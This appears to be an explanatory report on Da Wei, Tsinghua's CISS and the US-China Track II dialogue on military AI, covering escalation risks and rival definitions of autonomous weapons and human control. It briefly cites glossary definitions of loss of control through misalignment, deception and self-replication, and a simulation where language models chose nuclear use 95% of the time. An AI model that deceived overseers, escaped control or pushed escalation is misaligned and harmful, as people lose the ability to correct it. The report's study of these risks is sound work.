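# Da Wei and Tsinghua's CISS on Military AI and Human Control

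## Da Wei, CISS and the dialogue with Brookings

Da Wei, a Chinese scholar of international relations, directs the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue between Chinese and American experts on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Armed forces are building AI into intelligence analysis, early warning, command links, combat platforms and military decision-making, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode. The experts in the dialogue fear that a fault in such a system, or a wrong guess about why it acted, could start a fight between the two countries that neither government wanted.

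Da studies US security and foreign policy and US-China relations. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' short biography, *Da Wei*, he earned his doctorate at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and worked there for more than two decades. The newsletter Pekingnology's *Da Wei on China-U.S. Relations following Xi-Biden meeting in San Francisco* gives his last post there as director of the Institute of American Studies, in its introduction to a podcast interview from late 2023.

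### The Track II dialogue

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is an organised series of talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. They cannot sign agreements, give a navy orders or inspect missiles, but they can discuss subjects that officials avoid, learn what the other side means by a word, and pass on what they learn to people in office. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five essays by members of the CISS project. In one, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, calls Track II a supplementary channel in which scholars and retired officers build a consensus that can eventually support official talks. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026), another episode of the centre's podcast, discussed whether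 Track II amounts to "merely talking".

Several participants described the origins of the dialogue in Brookings' January 2025 webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Chris Meserole, who helped to start it while at Brookings, said there was already much talk of an AI arms race in 2018, after the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players. He feared a familiar pattern in which one power invests in a new military technology, its rival notices and invests too, and the build-up ends in a conflict that neither side wanted. Trust was low, and the two governments hardly communicated about AI. A bilateral dialogue also seemed to Meserole the better place to begin because, in his reading of nuclear history, non-proliferation norms developed between two powers first and then spread to others.

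According to Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, Brookings first approached the centre in July 2019, after a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference hosted by Tsinghua. Brookings asked the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could hold their own dialogue. The first round took place that October.

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams have met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024. By January 2025 the teams had held 11 rounds, and Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, announced that the next would take place on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference that February. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026.

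Kahl was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games for the dialogue, joined him at the webinar. The Chinese speakers were Xiao, the cyberspace specialist Lu Chuanying and Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue in 2023 through the working group on terminology. Da was not on the panel. Xiao said that more than twenty other Chinese experts contribute without attending every round.

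For the first few years the teams published nothing about the dialogue. Meserole thought the privacy and the dinners helped. He was especially pleased with a set of memos, written before the early rounds, in which each side described its understanding of how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not know how AI fails, they will expect China to field unsafe systems quickly and will be tempted to drop their own safeguards to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. A memo that shows a competent grasp of the failure modes partly removes this reason for dropping safeguards, at least for the people who read it.

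Schneider's games began as simple hypotheticals and grew more elaborate. The scenarios covered the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, AI-generated disinformation, and the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. The teams took on the nuclear scenario in their first attempt. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American players sat on the same team. The two delegations also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found the differences revealing because each side wrote about the dangers it took most seriously. Lu recalled that almost all the players stressed keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the machine does.

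The teams later began publishing their work, starting with a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Each side has now published three terminology reports, as well as research reports on phases of the project. Members of the two delegations also co-wrote Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

By spring 2024, according to Brookings, the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and should respect the legal principles of distinction (attackers must tell fighters from civilians) and proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive for the military gain). They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl noted with pride that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this last principle in Lima in November 2024. The timing fits his suggestion that the dialogue influenced them, but he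 offered no evidence that officials took the idea from it, and both governments had their own reasons to hold it. Xiao, who was more sober, thought the experts had built real understanding among themselves, but that tension between the governments had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". She said new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

Some differences remained between the two sides. Hass observed that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas, would arrive soon or at all. Dong attributed this to a Chinese tendency to see intelligence as endless learning from experience. The difference may be shrinking. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), pointed to heads of leading Chinese AI companies who now talk publicly about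 preparing for AGI.

### What Da Wei argues

Da writes about the US–China relationship as a whole, and the weapons he mentions are mostly ships and aircraft. He starts from the view that the rivalry will last. In the 2023 podcast, he said that the negative side of the relationship had become dominant and would remain so, but that the two governments could control the level of confrontation. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship*, Da (2025) still included competition in a calmer future and asked the two countries to regulate its intensity.

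*Stability Without Improvement*, published by China-US Focus, paraphrases Da Wei's remarks at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in September 2025. He observed that neither China nor the United States had strong incentives to improve ties, though both were focused on managing risk. In the interview that follows the paraphrase, he said that stability was possible and that "genuine improvement will be very difficult".

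In Phoenix Weekly's *中美关系进入“调适期”* (2026), Da argues that China and the United States have reasons to manage risk despite having little appetite for friendship. Americans have learned that unlimited competition with China is expensive, while China feels safer now that it has made technological breakthroughs and acquired ways to retaliate. He expects neither a return to the old interdependence nor a complete break. He sees the task as *tiaoshi* (调适), or adjustment, in which the two countries find a way to live with a competition that will not end.

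The weak point in Da's argument is the evidence that both governments reliably want to manage crises. In the 2025 essay he cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 as a case in which leaders moved quickly to steady relations. But in the 2023 podcast he had cited it as one of the events that made people doubt the promise of stability the two presidents had given in Bali a few months before. The next summit came nine months after the balloon, and an accident that unfolds in minutes would leave no time for that kind of recovery.

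His practical advice on military risk concerns people more than machines. He told the podcast that hotlines and regular meetings between officers could prepare the way for confidence-building measures (steps that lower suspicion without limiting weapons) and for rules on what to do when ships or aircraft collide. He also reported a Chinese objection to the whole idea of "guardrails", which is that rules that make encounters safer could let the United States go on infringing on China's interests at less risk to itself. He called the objection reasonable to some extent, but still favoured the military talks because he did not want soldiers to die over a minor crisis. In the 2025 essay he proposed that the United States fly fewer reconnaissance missions near the Chinese coast and gather intelligence by satellite and other technical means instead.

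His remarks on AI are brief. In 2023, while discussing the separation of the two countries' high-tech industries, he asked whether either country could "just trust AI technology developed by the other side". At Xiangshan he named technological advance as one of the uncertainties in relations between major powers. He said the most about AI in an interview of 10 November 2026, Yicai Global's *China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*. He called AI the most important issue between the two countries and their rivalry in it "almost a zero-sum game", with little room for negotiation. He saw common interests in two areas, the danger of AI becoming uncontrollable and its malicious use by companies, terrorists or individuals, and he expected future talks to focus on them.

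Military use is missing from that list. Direct statements by Da on military AI, autonomous weapons or human control of nuclear launch are scarce, and he takes no position on any of them in the podcast, the Xiangshan interview or the 2025 essay. His August 2025 article, *China Must Shoulder a Greater Historical Responsibility*, does raise nuclear risk, as part of a wider plea for China to protect international trade and security mechanisms. His colleagues have written about military AI in more detail. *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (Zhu 2021), a CISS report, discusses the militarisation of AI and how China and the United States might respond to it together. Xiao, Sun, Lu, Dong and Qi Haotian wrote the June 2026 collection, in which Qi's essay deals with military applications. Their work should not be read as stating Da's view.

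### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

In May 2026 Xi Jinping proposed calling the U.S.-China relationship one of "constructive strategic stability", and Donald Trump agreed. That same month, Da and the doctoral student Zhou Wuhua published a long article on the phrase (Tsinghua CISS, *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations*, 2026). Da (2026) explained it to American readers in September in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente*. He takes it to mean a new equilibrium in which both sides keep the relationship from getting worse and cooperate where their interests allow, and he says it "does not refer to nuclear détente".

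Arms control specialists use the term more narrowly, as does the American side's glossary in the Brookings dialogue, to mean a situation in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using force. Trade, summits and cordial relations are not part of this definition.

A relationship can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. Two governments might meet often and trade heavily while each installs warning systems that cut the time for a decision to a few minutes, so that in a crisis both feel pressure to shoot first. Their relationship would be stable in Da's sense but unstable in the military one. The reverse would be true of two bitter enemies whose nuclear forces could each survive an attack. The military sense usually applies when a CISS scholar writes that AI threatens strategic stability, but Da is not making a claim about missiles when he writes that strategic stability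 is within reach.

The origin of the phrase "constructive strategic stability" is disputed. CISS credits it to Xi. According to an essay from the think tank CIRSD, "strategic stability" came from the American side, which wanted guardrails, and China added "constructive" because it wanted cooperation. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* warns that the phrase could become a trap for the United States, with Chinese media and analysts labeling any unwelcome American act a breach of the supposed consensus.

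### How independent is CISS?

That suspicion extends to the centre itself. Its founding chair was Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and its director explained Xi's formula in print within weeks of its adoption. When Da's essay on détente appeared, a former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested that Beijing had probably approved it, according to Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026). This is an informed guess that nobody has confirmed. In early 2023 the newsletter Sinification's *How China Should Engage with the US and the World* introduced Da as a moderate voice, and noted that he framed his arguments in officially promoted concepts and rhetoric. Xiao's essay in the 2026 collection has a similar tilt, assigning responsibility to both countries but asking only the American government to change its mindset. A scholar who works under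 such limits may be sincere in everything he publishes and still leave out what he cannot say, and an outsider cannot measure how much is missing.

The limits do leave Da some room. On the centre's podcast in 2023, the host complained of American provocations. Da answered that the United States has a legal right to sail through the Taiwan Strait, because most of it is high seas, but he objected to the political purpose of the voyages. In the 2025 essay he suggested that Beijing hold fewer military exercises around Taiwan if Washington formally opposed the island's independence.

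Defenders of the dialogue can also argue that government connections are useful. A Chinese professor without them could speak more freely, but no official would need to listen, and Americans would learn little from him about what Beijing might accept. Brookings wrote in 2024 that the teams had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. That purpose requires people with access on both sides, such as Kahl, who came from the Pentagon. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reported that the governments have since taken up the subject themselves, agreeing at the September 2026 summit in Washington to an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

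This reply works best for the diplomats, because access to the foreign ministry does not bring access to the armed forces. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from about 2022, complained in its subtitle that China's military did not want to talk. About four years later, Sun still advised the two countries to build on the principles they already shared before rushing into substantive military dialogue.

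## How military AI could start or worsen a crisis

Two navies need to agree on what words such as "escalation" and "control" mean before they can discuss an accident. The American team's glossary, which Brookings (2024) has extended twice since its release, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold or provokes a reply that crosses one. A threshold is a line that at least one participant considers significant, such as the first shot or the first death. Escalation is intentional if the state wanted this to happen, and unintentional if the state did not mean to cross the line or did not foresee that its actions would do so. Since each participant has its own thresholds, a government can escalate unintentionally by misjudging what the other side will tolerate, even when all its equipment works.

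The American glossary defines "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The causes it lists include misalignment (the system pursues goals that people did not intend), deception and self-replication. An "out of control AI-powered military crisis" is a situation between states, and it can arise in two ways. A design flaw or technical failure may set off a chain reaction among machines that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. The second way can occur even if operators still control every machine. A government uses an AI-powered system, deliberately or not, in conditions where governments can no longer tell which of their own moves will escalate the crisis or whether the other side's moves are intentional.

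The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader. It says people have lost control if the system does not pursue the objectives they intended, or if they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the definition for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which Da approved for release. When the teams met in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 risk-related terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

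The "or" matters if, for example, a patrol drone heads for the wrong island but turns back as soon as its operator tells it to. Li's definition covers this because the drone departed from its objective, but the American definition does not, since the operator could still direct it. If a Chinese officer told an American counterpart during an incident that his side had lost control of a drone, he might mean only that it had strayed, while the American might conclude that nobody could stop it.

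Li's entry also covers terrorists who use AI to learn how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The American definition leaves this out, since a chatbot that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user asks. Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or trains the group and helps plan its military actions, but it has "effective control" of a particular act only if it gave direct orders for it. A navy that built a drone and planned its patrol but never ordered it to fire would seem to pass the first test and fail the second, and governments could argue for a long time about which test applied.

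### Sisson's four phases

Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. It begins with a technical failure or a government's use of an AI-enabled system. The system then takes an action that other states see. The action has effects, such as civilian deaths or damage to a ship. Finally, the injured state responds by containing the damage, fighting the force it holds responsible, or retaliating. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those can fail and restart the cycle.

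Sisson lists three types of technical failure and four types of government use that can begin a crisis. From outside, they can look alike. For example, if Country A's unmanned boat were patrolling near a disputed reef and suddenly sped towards a nearby frigate from Country B, any of the seven could explain it.

| Cause in Sisson's model | What it could be in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | The software mistakes a sharp turn by the frigate for an attack, and engineers can later trace the fault |
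| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | The software makes the same mistake, and nobody can find out why |
| Unintentional signal distortion | A solar storm corrupts the boat's navigation signal |
| Intentional disruption | A sends the boat to jam the frigate's radar |
| Intentional destruction | A sends the boat to ram the frigate |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | An operator sends the boat on a jamming run without permission |
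| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | A local commander orders the ramming without permission |

Suppose the true cause is the identifiable error. The frigate turned to avoid a fishing boat, the drone's software labelled the turn an attack, and the drone hit the frigate and injured two sailors. The frigate's crew then sank the drone. To Country B, the collision looks like a deliberate ramming. The frigate's captain cannot see whether a person or a program was steering the drone, and Colin Kahl points out in his reply to Sisson that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside whether a drone contains AI.

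Country A can make the opposite mistake. Before it went silent, the drone reported to A's headquarters a hostile manoeuvre by the frigate and then a collision. The officers who read this log have no reason yet to doubt it, and would conclude from it that B attacked first. When B says that the drone malfunctioned, A may take this for a cover story. If A then sends ten more drones running the same software, they will have the same fault, and tensions in the area will already be much higher.

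Chinese experts have discussed similar cases. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organisation, held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), in one scenario a military decision-support system misidentified civilian vessels. The participants worried about poor training data and the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to communicate after such an incident. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao warns more generally that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Opaque and autonomous systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack, and she thinks this ambiguity could itself be destabilising.

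### Which dangers should come first?

Sisson asks how two governments with limited patience for each other might rank possible failures, since they cannot negotiate about all of them. She objects to the familiar method of multiplying an event's probability by the seriousness of its harm, because there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis.

Some invented numbers show how badly this damages the method. Suppose a drone collision has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a year and a harm of 10 on some scale, so that its score, probability times harm, is 0.1. Suppose a false warning of nuclear attack has a harm of 10,000. It scores 10 if its probability is 1 in 1,000, which makes it a hundred times as important as the collision, but only 0.01 if its probability is 1 in 1,000,000, which makes it a tenth as important. The order changes at 1 in 100,000, and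 there is no record of past AI-powered crises from which to judge whether the true probability is above or below that. Each delegation could choose a probability that put its preferred topic first, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Sisson's second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of system, such as surveillance or command and control, could cause a crisis. This avoids estimating probabilities, but people cannot foresee every scenario. The count also depends on how finely they divide the scenarios. A planner who lists drone collisions separately by sea, weather and type of ship will get a high count even if the danger is small. Her third method ranks systems by maturity, meaning how soon they will be ready for military use. Negotiators would have to keep revising that list as the technology changed. She says governments could also combine any of the methods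 with a judgement of how severely civilians would suffer. She finds no basis for trusting one method more than another, but does not think this justifies doing nothing.

Sun Chenghao accepts most of this in his reply and tries to make it more practical. He favours a hybrid approach in which governments deal first with mature systems but keep monitoring newer ones, because ranking by maturity alone would miss an immature technology that was suddenly put into use. He also wants militaries to keep detailed logs of AI errors, sorted by type and impact. For errors that nobody can explain, regular reports would list each time a system behaved very differently from what its operators expected, such as when a drone misidentified a target.

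Over several years, such logs could supply some of the evidence that the probability method lacks, but they would provide more evidence about common faults than about the rare ones that could start a war. A log also helps in a crisis only if the other side believes it, and in the invented case it was the log that misled Country A.

Sun also raises a difficulty in the action phase. Many missiles and bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and some communication satellites serve both kinds of mission. A government that sees such a missile being readied cannot tell from the hardware which kind of attack to expect. He thinks separating conventional and nuclear systems technically may be impractical or even counterproductive, and would focus on judging the intent behind an activation as it happens. That would be hard for officers to do, because they may not yet know whether a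 person or a fault caused the activation.

### Is it a security dilemma?

Xiao's reply focuses more on fear between states than on machines, and explains that fear through the security dilemma, an idea the political scientist John Herz proposed in 1950. With no world authority to protect them and no certainty about their rivals' intentions, states that arm for their own safety leave everyone less secure. This accounts for the kind of build-up that Meserole feared, and Xiao sees the same pattern in AI. Washington speaks of winning the AI race and restricts technology exports in the name of national security, and Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to contain China. She thinks any confidence-building measure will depend on rebuilding basic trust, and that a technical discussion about ranking risks could be a good place to start.

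Xiao's diagnosis, the security dilemma, fits the arms race better than it fits the problem Sisson raised. Sisson wrote that there was no accepted way to estimate the probability of a crisis, and Xiao suggests that this touched on the security dilemma. But two close allies would have the same problem, because it comes from a lack of data about how military AI systems fail in the field.

Other Chinese writing shows the dilemma more plainly. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two scholars in Shanghai, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in US armaments on China–US strategic stability") that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and crisis escalation more likely. They recommend global rules and cooperation with the United States, but also that China greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled fighting capability. American planners would probably cite that buildup as a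 reason to develop military AI faster.

Qi Haotian, writing in the 2026 collection, thinks the situation is worse than a security dilemma because both countries hope to use the new technology to change things in their own favour, not merely to protect what they have. They could "win the race but lose security". His disagreement with Xiao matters in practice because credible reassurance should slow a race driven by fear, but if ambition also drives it, a government might believe every reassurance and still press on.

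In her closing comment, Sisson concedes that her model leaves out both the technical detail and the political setting. She wrote it because she thought most discussion of the subject was either too technical for decision-makers to use or too abstract to yield principles. She hopes it will structure talks for people who want to do preparatory work, and does not offer it "to prove or to predict". This is a fair defence of the four phases, which give both sides a common way to analyse an incident. The rankings are harder to defend this way, because a government deciding which danger to address this year needs some estimate of what is likely.

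### From a patrol boat to nuclear forces

Qi sorts the dangers by the level of war at which they arise. At the tactical level, AI processes intelligence faster, makes unmanned systems more autonomous and shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. The two militaries compete most directly at this level. Each application is fairly limited in scope, but Qi warns that an incident can still spread and escalate, as the drone incident at the reef might.

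At the theatre level, which covers a whole region of operations, software combines information from many sources and helps commanders direct forces across services and domains. A mistake at this level affects more units, and the fighting may move too fast for human commanders to control. Qi adds that the system might "seduce" commanders. A commander who receives a quick, confident recommendation may stop asking whether it is right. In Qi's view, AI at this level can become a "risk amplifier" that turns an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

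At the strategic level, a country deters a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. AI-assisted reconnaissance could help a stronger state find those weapons, and might tempt it to destroy them first. If the weaker state doubts that its forces would survive, it faces what Qi calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma. Believing that its missiles are exposed is enough to create this pressure, even if it is wrong about the other side's technology. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American one at 3,700, which makes the fear easier to understand from Beijing's position. Qi suggests, among other remedies, that both countries pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

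Less time to decide makes all of this worse. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and consider a reply. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely on AI-enabled guidance, can get much closer before anyone detects them, and may cut that to less than ten minutes. According to the same commentary, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and discarded them later. In a crisis lasting eight minutes, leaders would have no time to reconsider. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* also warns that AI speeds up crises, and that a cyberattack on satellite ground stations could damage nuclear command systems and cause unintended escalation.

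### Chinese military writing on controlled escalation

These fears conflict with an older strand of Chinese military thought. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, describes theories that China can manage a crisis skilfully and gain from it. According to official guidance for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) from 2013, measured escalation could serve political goals. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA text on doctrine, gives prominence to "war situation control", the ability to steer the course of a conflict. The theorists were less confident about nuclear escalation, and they have become somewhat more cautious about conventional war in recent years.

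Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared this theory with more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Most of the writers work for the PLA or for organisations in the defence industry. In almost every article that discussed escalation, the writers argued that AI would make it harder to control. Some feared the speed of the fighting or the risks of handing decisions to machines, and others expected countries to deploy systems before testing them properly. Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology thought that using military AI on a large scale would make the outbreak of crises more uncertain and harder to control.

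The articles are good evidence that people inside China's defence establishment have this worry, and that it is not just something CISS scholars tell foreigners. They are weaker evidence of what the PLA would do. Bresnick does not treat them as official guidance, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. The danger would come from a commander who still believes in measured escalation but has equipment that makes escalation hard to measure. In the invented case, Country A might jam B's radar for an hour as a limited warning, and B's software might classify the jamming as the start of an attack.

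### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test these fears in a real nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. The best-known recent one, from King's College London, made headlines in February 2026. It put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of a state's decisions in international crises, including whether to use nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, the models chose to use them 95% of the time.

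The figure is a good reason not to give a language model command of a nuclear force. But it does not estimate the chance of war or distinguish the use of one small weapon from an all-out strike. Such results can also depend on how the researchers describe the crisis and which options they offer. A model has nothing at stake, no family in the target city, and no officers who might refuse an order. It can learn about nuclear war only from what people have written, since two nuclear powers have never fought one. A simulation can show how models tend to act, but not how a frightened president or general would respond to their advice.

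AI Frontiers argues that the scenario is unrealistic because leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. China's command system reserves the launch decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals found none for AI that would make nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive about the launch order itself, but the commentary agrees that AI can still lead humans into war through arms racing, miscalculation and haste.

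For Qi, the harder problem arises before anyone gives the order. He writes that AI enters the strategic system at many points, so managing it takes much more than "controlling the button". A leader could reject every recommendation from a machine and still rely on a warning that software had filtered, or on an analyst who had trusted the software. The experts in the China–Europe meetings shared a concern about over-reliance on AI recommendations. According to Tsinghua CISS, they advised slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge. Staff officers planning a retaliation over several hours could follow that advice, but the captain of the frigate probably could not with a drone closing at full speed.

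## Autonomous weapons and human control in the two glossaries

If the two governments promised to keep autonomous weapons away from each other's ships, each navy would have to decide which of its weapons the promise covered. They would probably draw the line in different places, because Chinese and American experts define an autonomous weapon differently. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, recall that the dialogue teams set up their working group on terminology because they kept understanding the same terms in different ways. (This Zhu is Zhu Rongsheng, a non-resident fellow at CISS.)

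Each delegation wrote its own glossary so that the other could see exactly what it meant. Neither is official. According to Brookings, the American experts borrowed from government publications where they could, but official policy overrides their definitions. They released their list on 30 August 2024, added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The Chinese counterpart to the first list is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Da Wei is not one of its 14 authors, who include two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

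The two teams set out to write parallel glossaries, though press commentary sometimes refers to a single shared one. *Preventing Blind Trust*, by Jeong and Yeo, describes efforts to develop a shared glossary, but correctly says that the two sides have no agreed text. The American glossary defines meaningful human control, although the paper says it has no entry for the term. Xiao and Zhu may have added to the confusion about a shared glossary by reporting "consensus on 25 terms" in April 2024. The lists published later that year cover nearly the same terms but often define them differently.

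### Where the definitions differ

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it | No single definition; separates "unacceptable" from "acceptable" weapons |
| Intelligent weapon | Defines intelligence only for unmanned systems, by the missions and settings they can handle and how little human help they need | Any weapon that AI, sensors and automation make partly able to decide, recognise targets, track and attack |
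| Autonomy | Achieving goals "independently, or with minimal supervision" | Under "autonomous control", deciding and acting "without human intervention" |
| Meaningful human control | Informed, conscious decisions by trained people who have enough information and a tested weapon | Human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike |
| Chain of decision | Four steps, from developing a target to validating it | Six steps, from identifying a target to ending or restarting the task |

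A limit on "intelligent weapons" would cover much more under the Chinese definition than under the American one. It would include a crewed fighter whose software picks out targets for the pilot, which the American definition excludes because someone is on board. The American definition of "autonomy" is broader than the Chinese one, since a drone can have a supervisor and still count as autonomous. Xiao and Zhu reported that the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, and thought this would complicate arms control.

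The two glossaries define meaningful human control differently. The Chinese authors note that the phrase is not an official military term, and their definition requires a person to confirm what the weapon is doing at certain moments. The American definition, taken from a primer by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, depends on what the person knows. An officer who presses "confirm" three times without understanding the target might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. The reverse might be true of an officer who studies an area carefully and then releases a weapon to hunt for targets there.

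The two entries on the chain of decision could cause a less obvious misunderstanding. The American steps come from ordinary targeting doctrine and do not mention AI. In the Chinese list, the AI system identifies the target, confirms that it is lawful, and then receives authority to act within set limits under human supervision. A promise of "target confirmation before every strike" could therefore mean a check by software. The Chinese list also fits badly with the Chinese entry on meaningful human control, which calls for people to confirm targets.

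Only the Chinese list defines how an attack ends. Its examples of reasons for stopping include success, a lack of resources and a task that has become pointless, but not a commander's order to break off. A separate Chinese entry on controllability requires that people be able to suspend or terminate a system's actions. The American glossary covers stopping under "governability", the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the invented collision at the reef, the frigate's captain would care far more about whether the drone could be stopped than about how it chose its course.

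### Directive 3000.09

The American definition of an autonomous weapon, from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the classification depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the weapon is. If a person chooses the target and the weapon only carries out the attack, as a fire-and-forget missile does, the weapon is semi-autonomous and has a human in the loop. If the weapon chooses its own target while an operator watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If it needs no operator after activation, the human is out of the loop.

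The directive permits all three. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a particular valley for one hour may have exercised enough judgment without approving any individual target. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard more strictly, saying that in practice it requires people to keep the ability to intervene and override. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the directive, which allows humans to be out of the loop.

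The directive's stricter requirements are procedural. Weapons must pass realistic tests. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or consult the operator. Weapons covered by the senior review also need approval from three top defence officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told reporters the directive banned no particular weapon and did not cover early research or field experiments. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so it is hard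 to judge how demanding the review is in practice.

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the human judgment requirement. About three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as US policy and dated the directive's latest revision to January 2023. Both accounts could be accurate, because a memo can change officials' priorities without changing the directive.

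On 5 June 2026, however, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. In a letter to the Pentagon, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left time for proper analysis, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and worried that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update in late July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to compare with China's position.

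### China's two classes of weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In a working paper of 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. The Chinese glossary repeats the five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

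- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, with no human intervention or control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets.
- It evolves, learning from its surroundings until its behaviour goes beyond what people predicted.

The paper says the list is not exhaustive, but it seems to require all five items together. If so, the ban would cover almost no weapons, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch, and few armies would want a weapon without one. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

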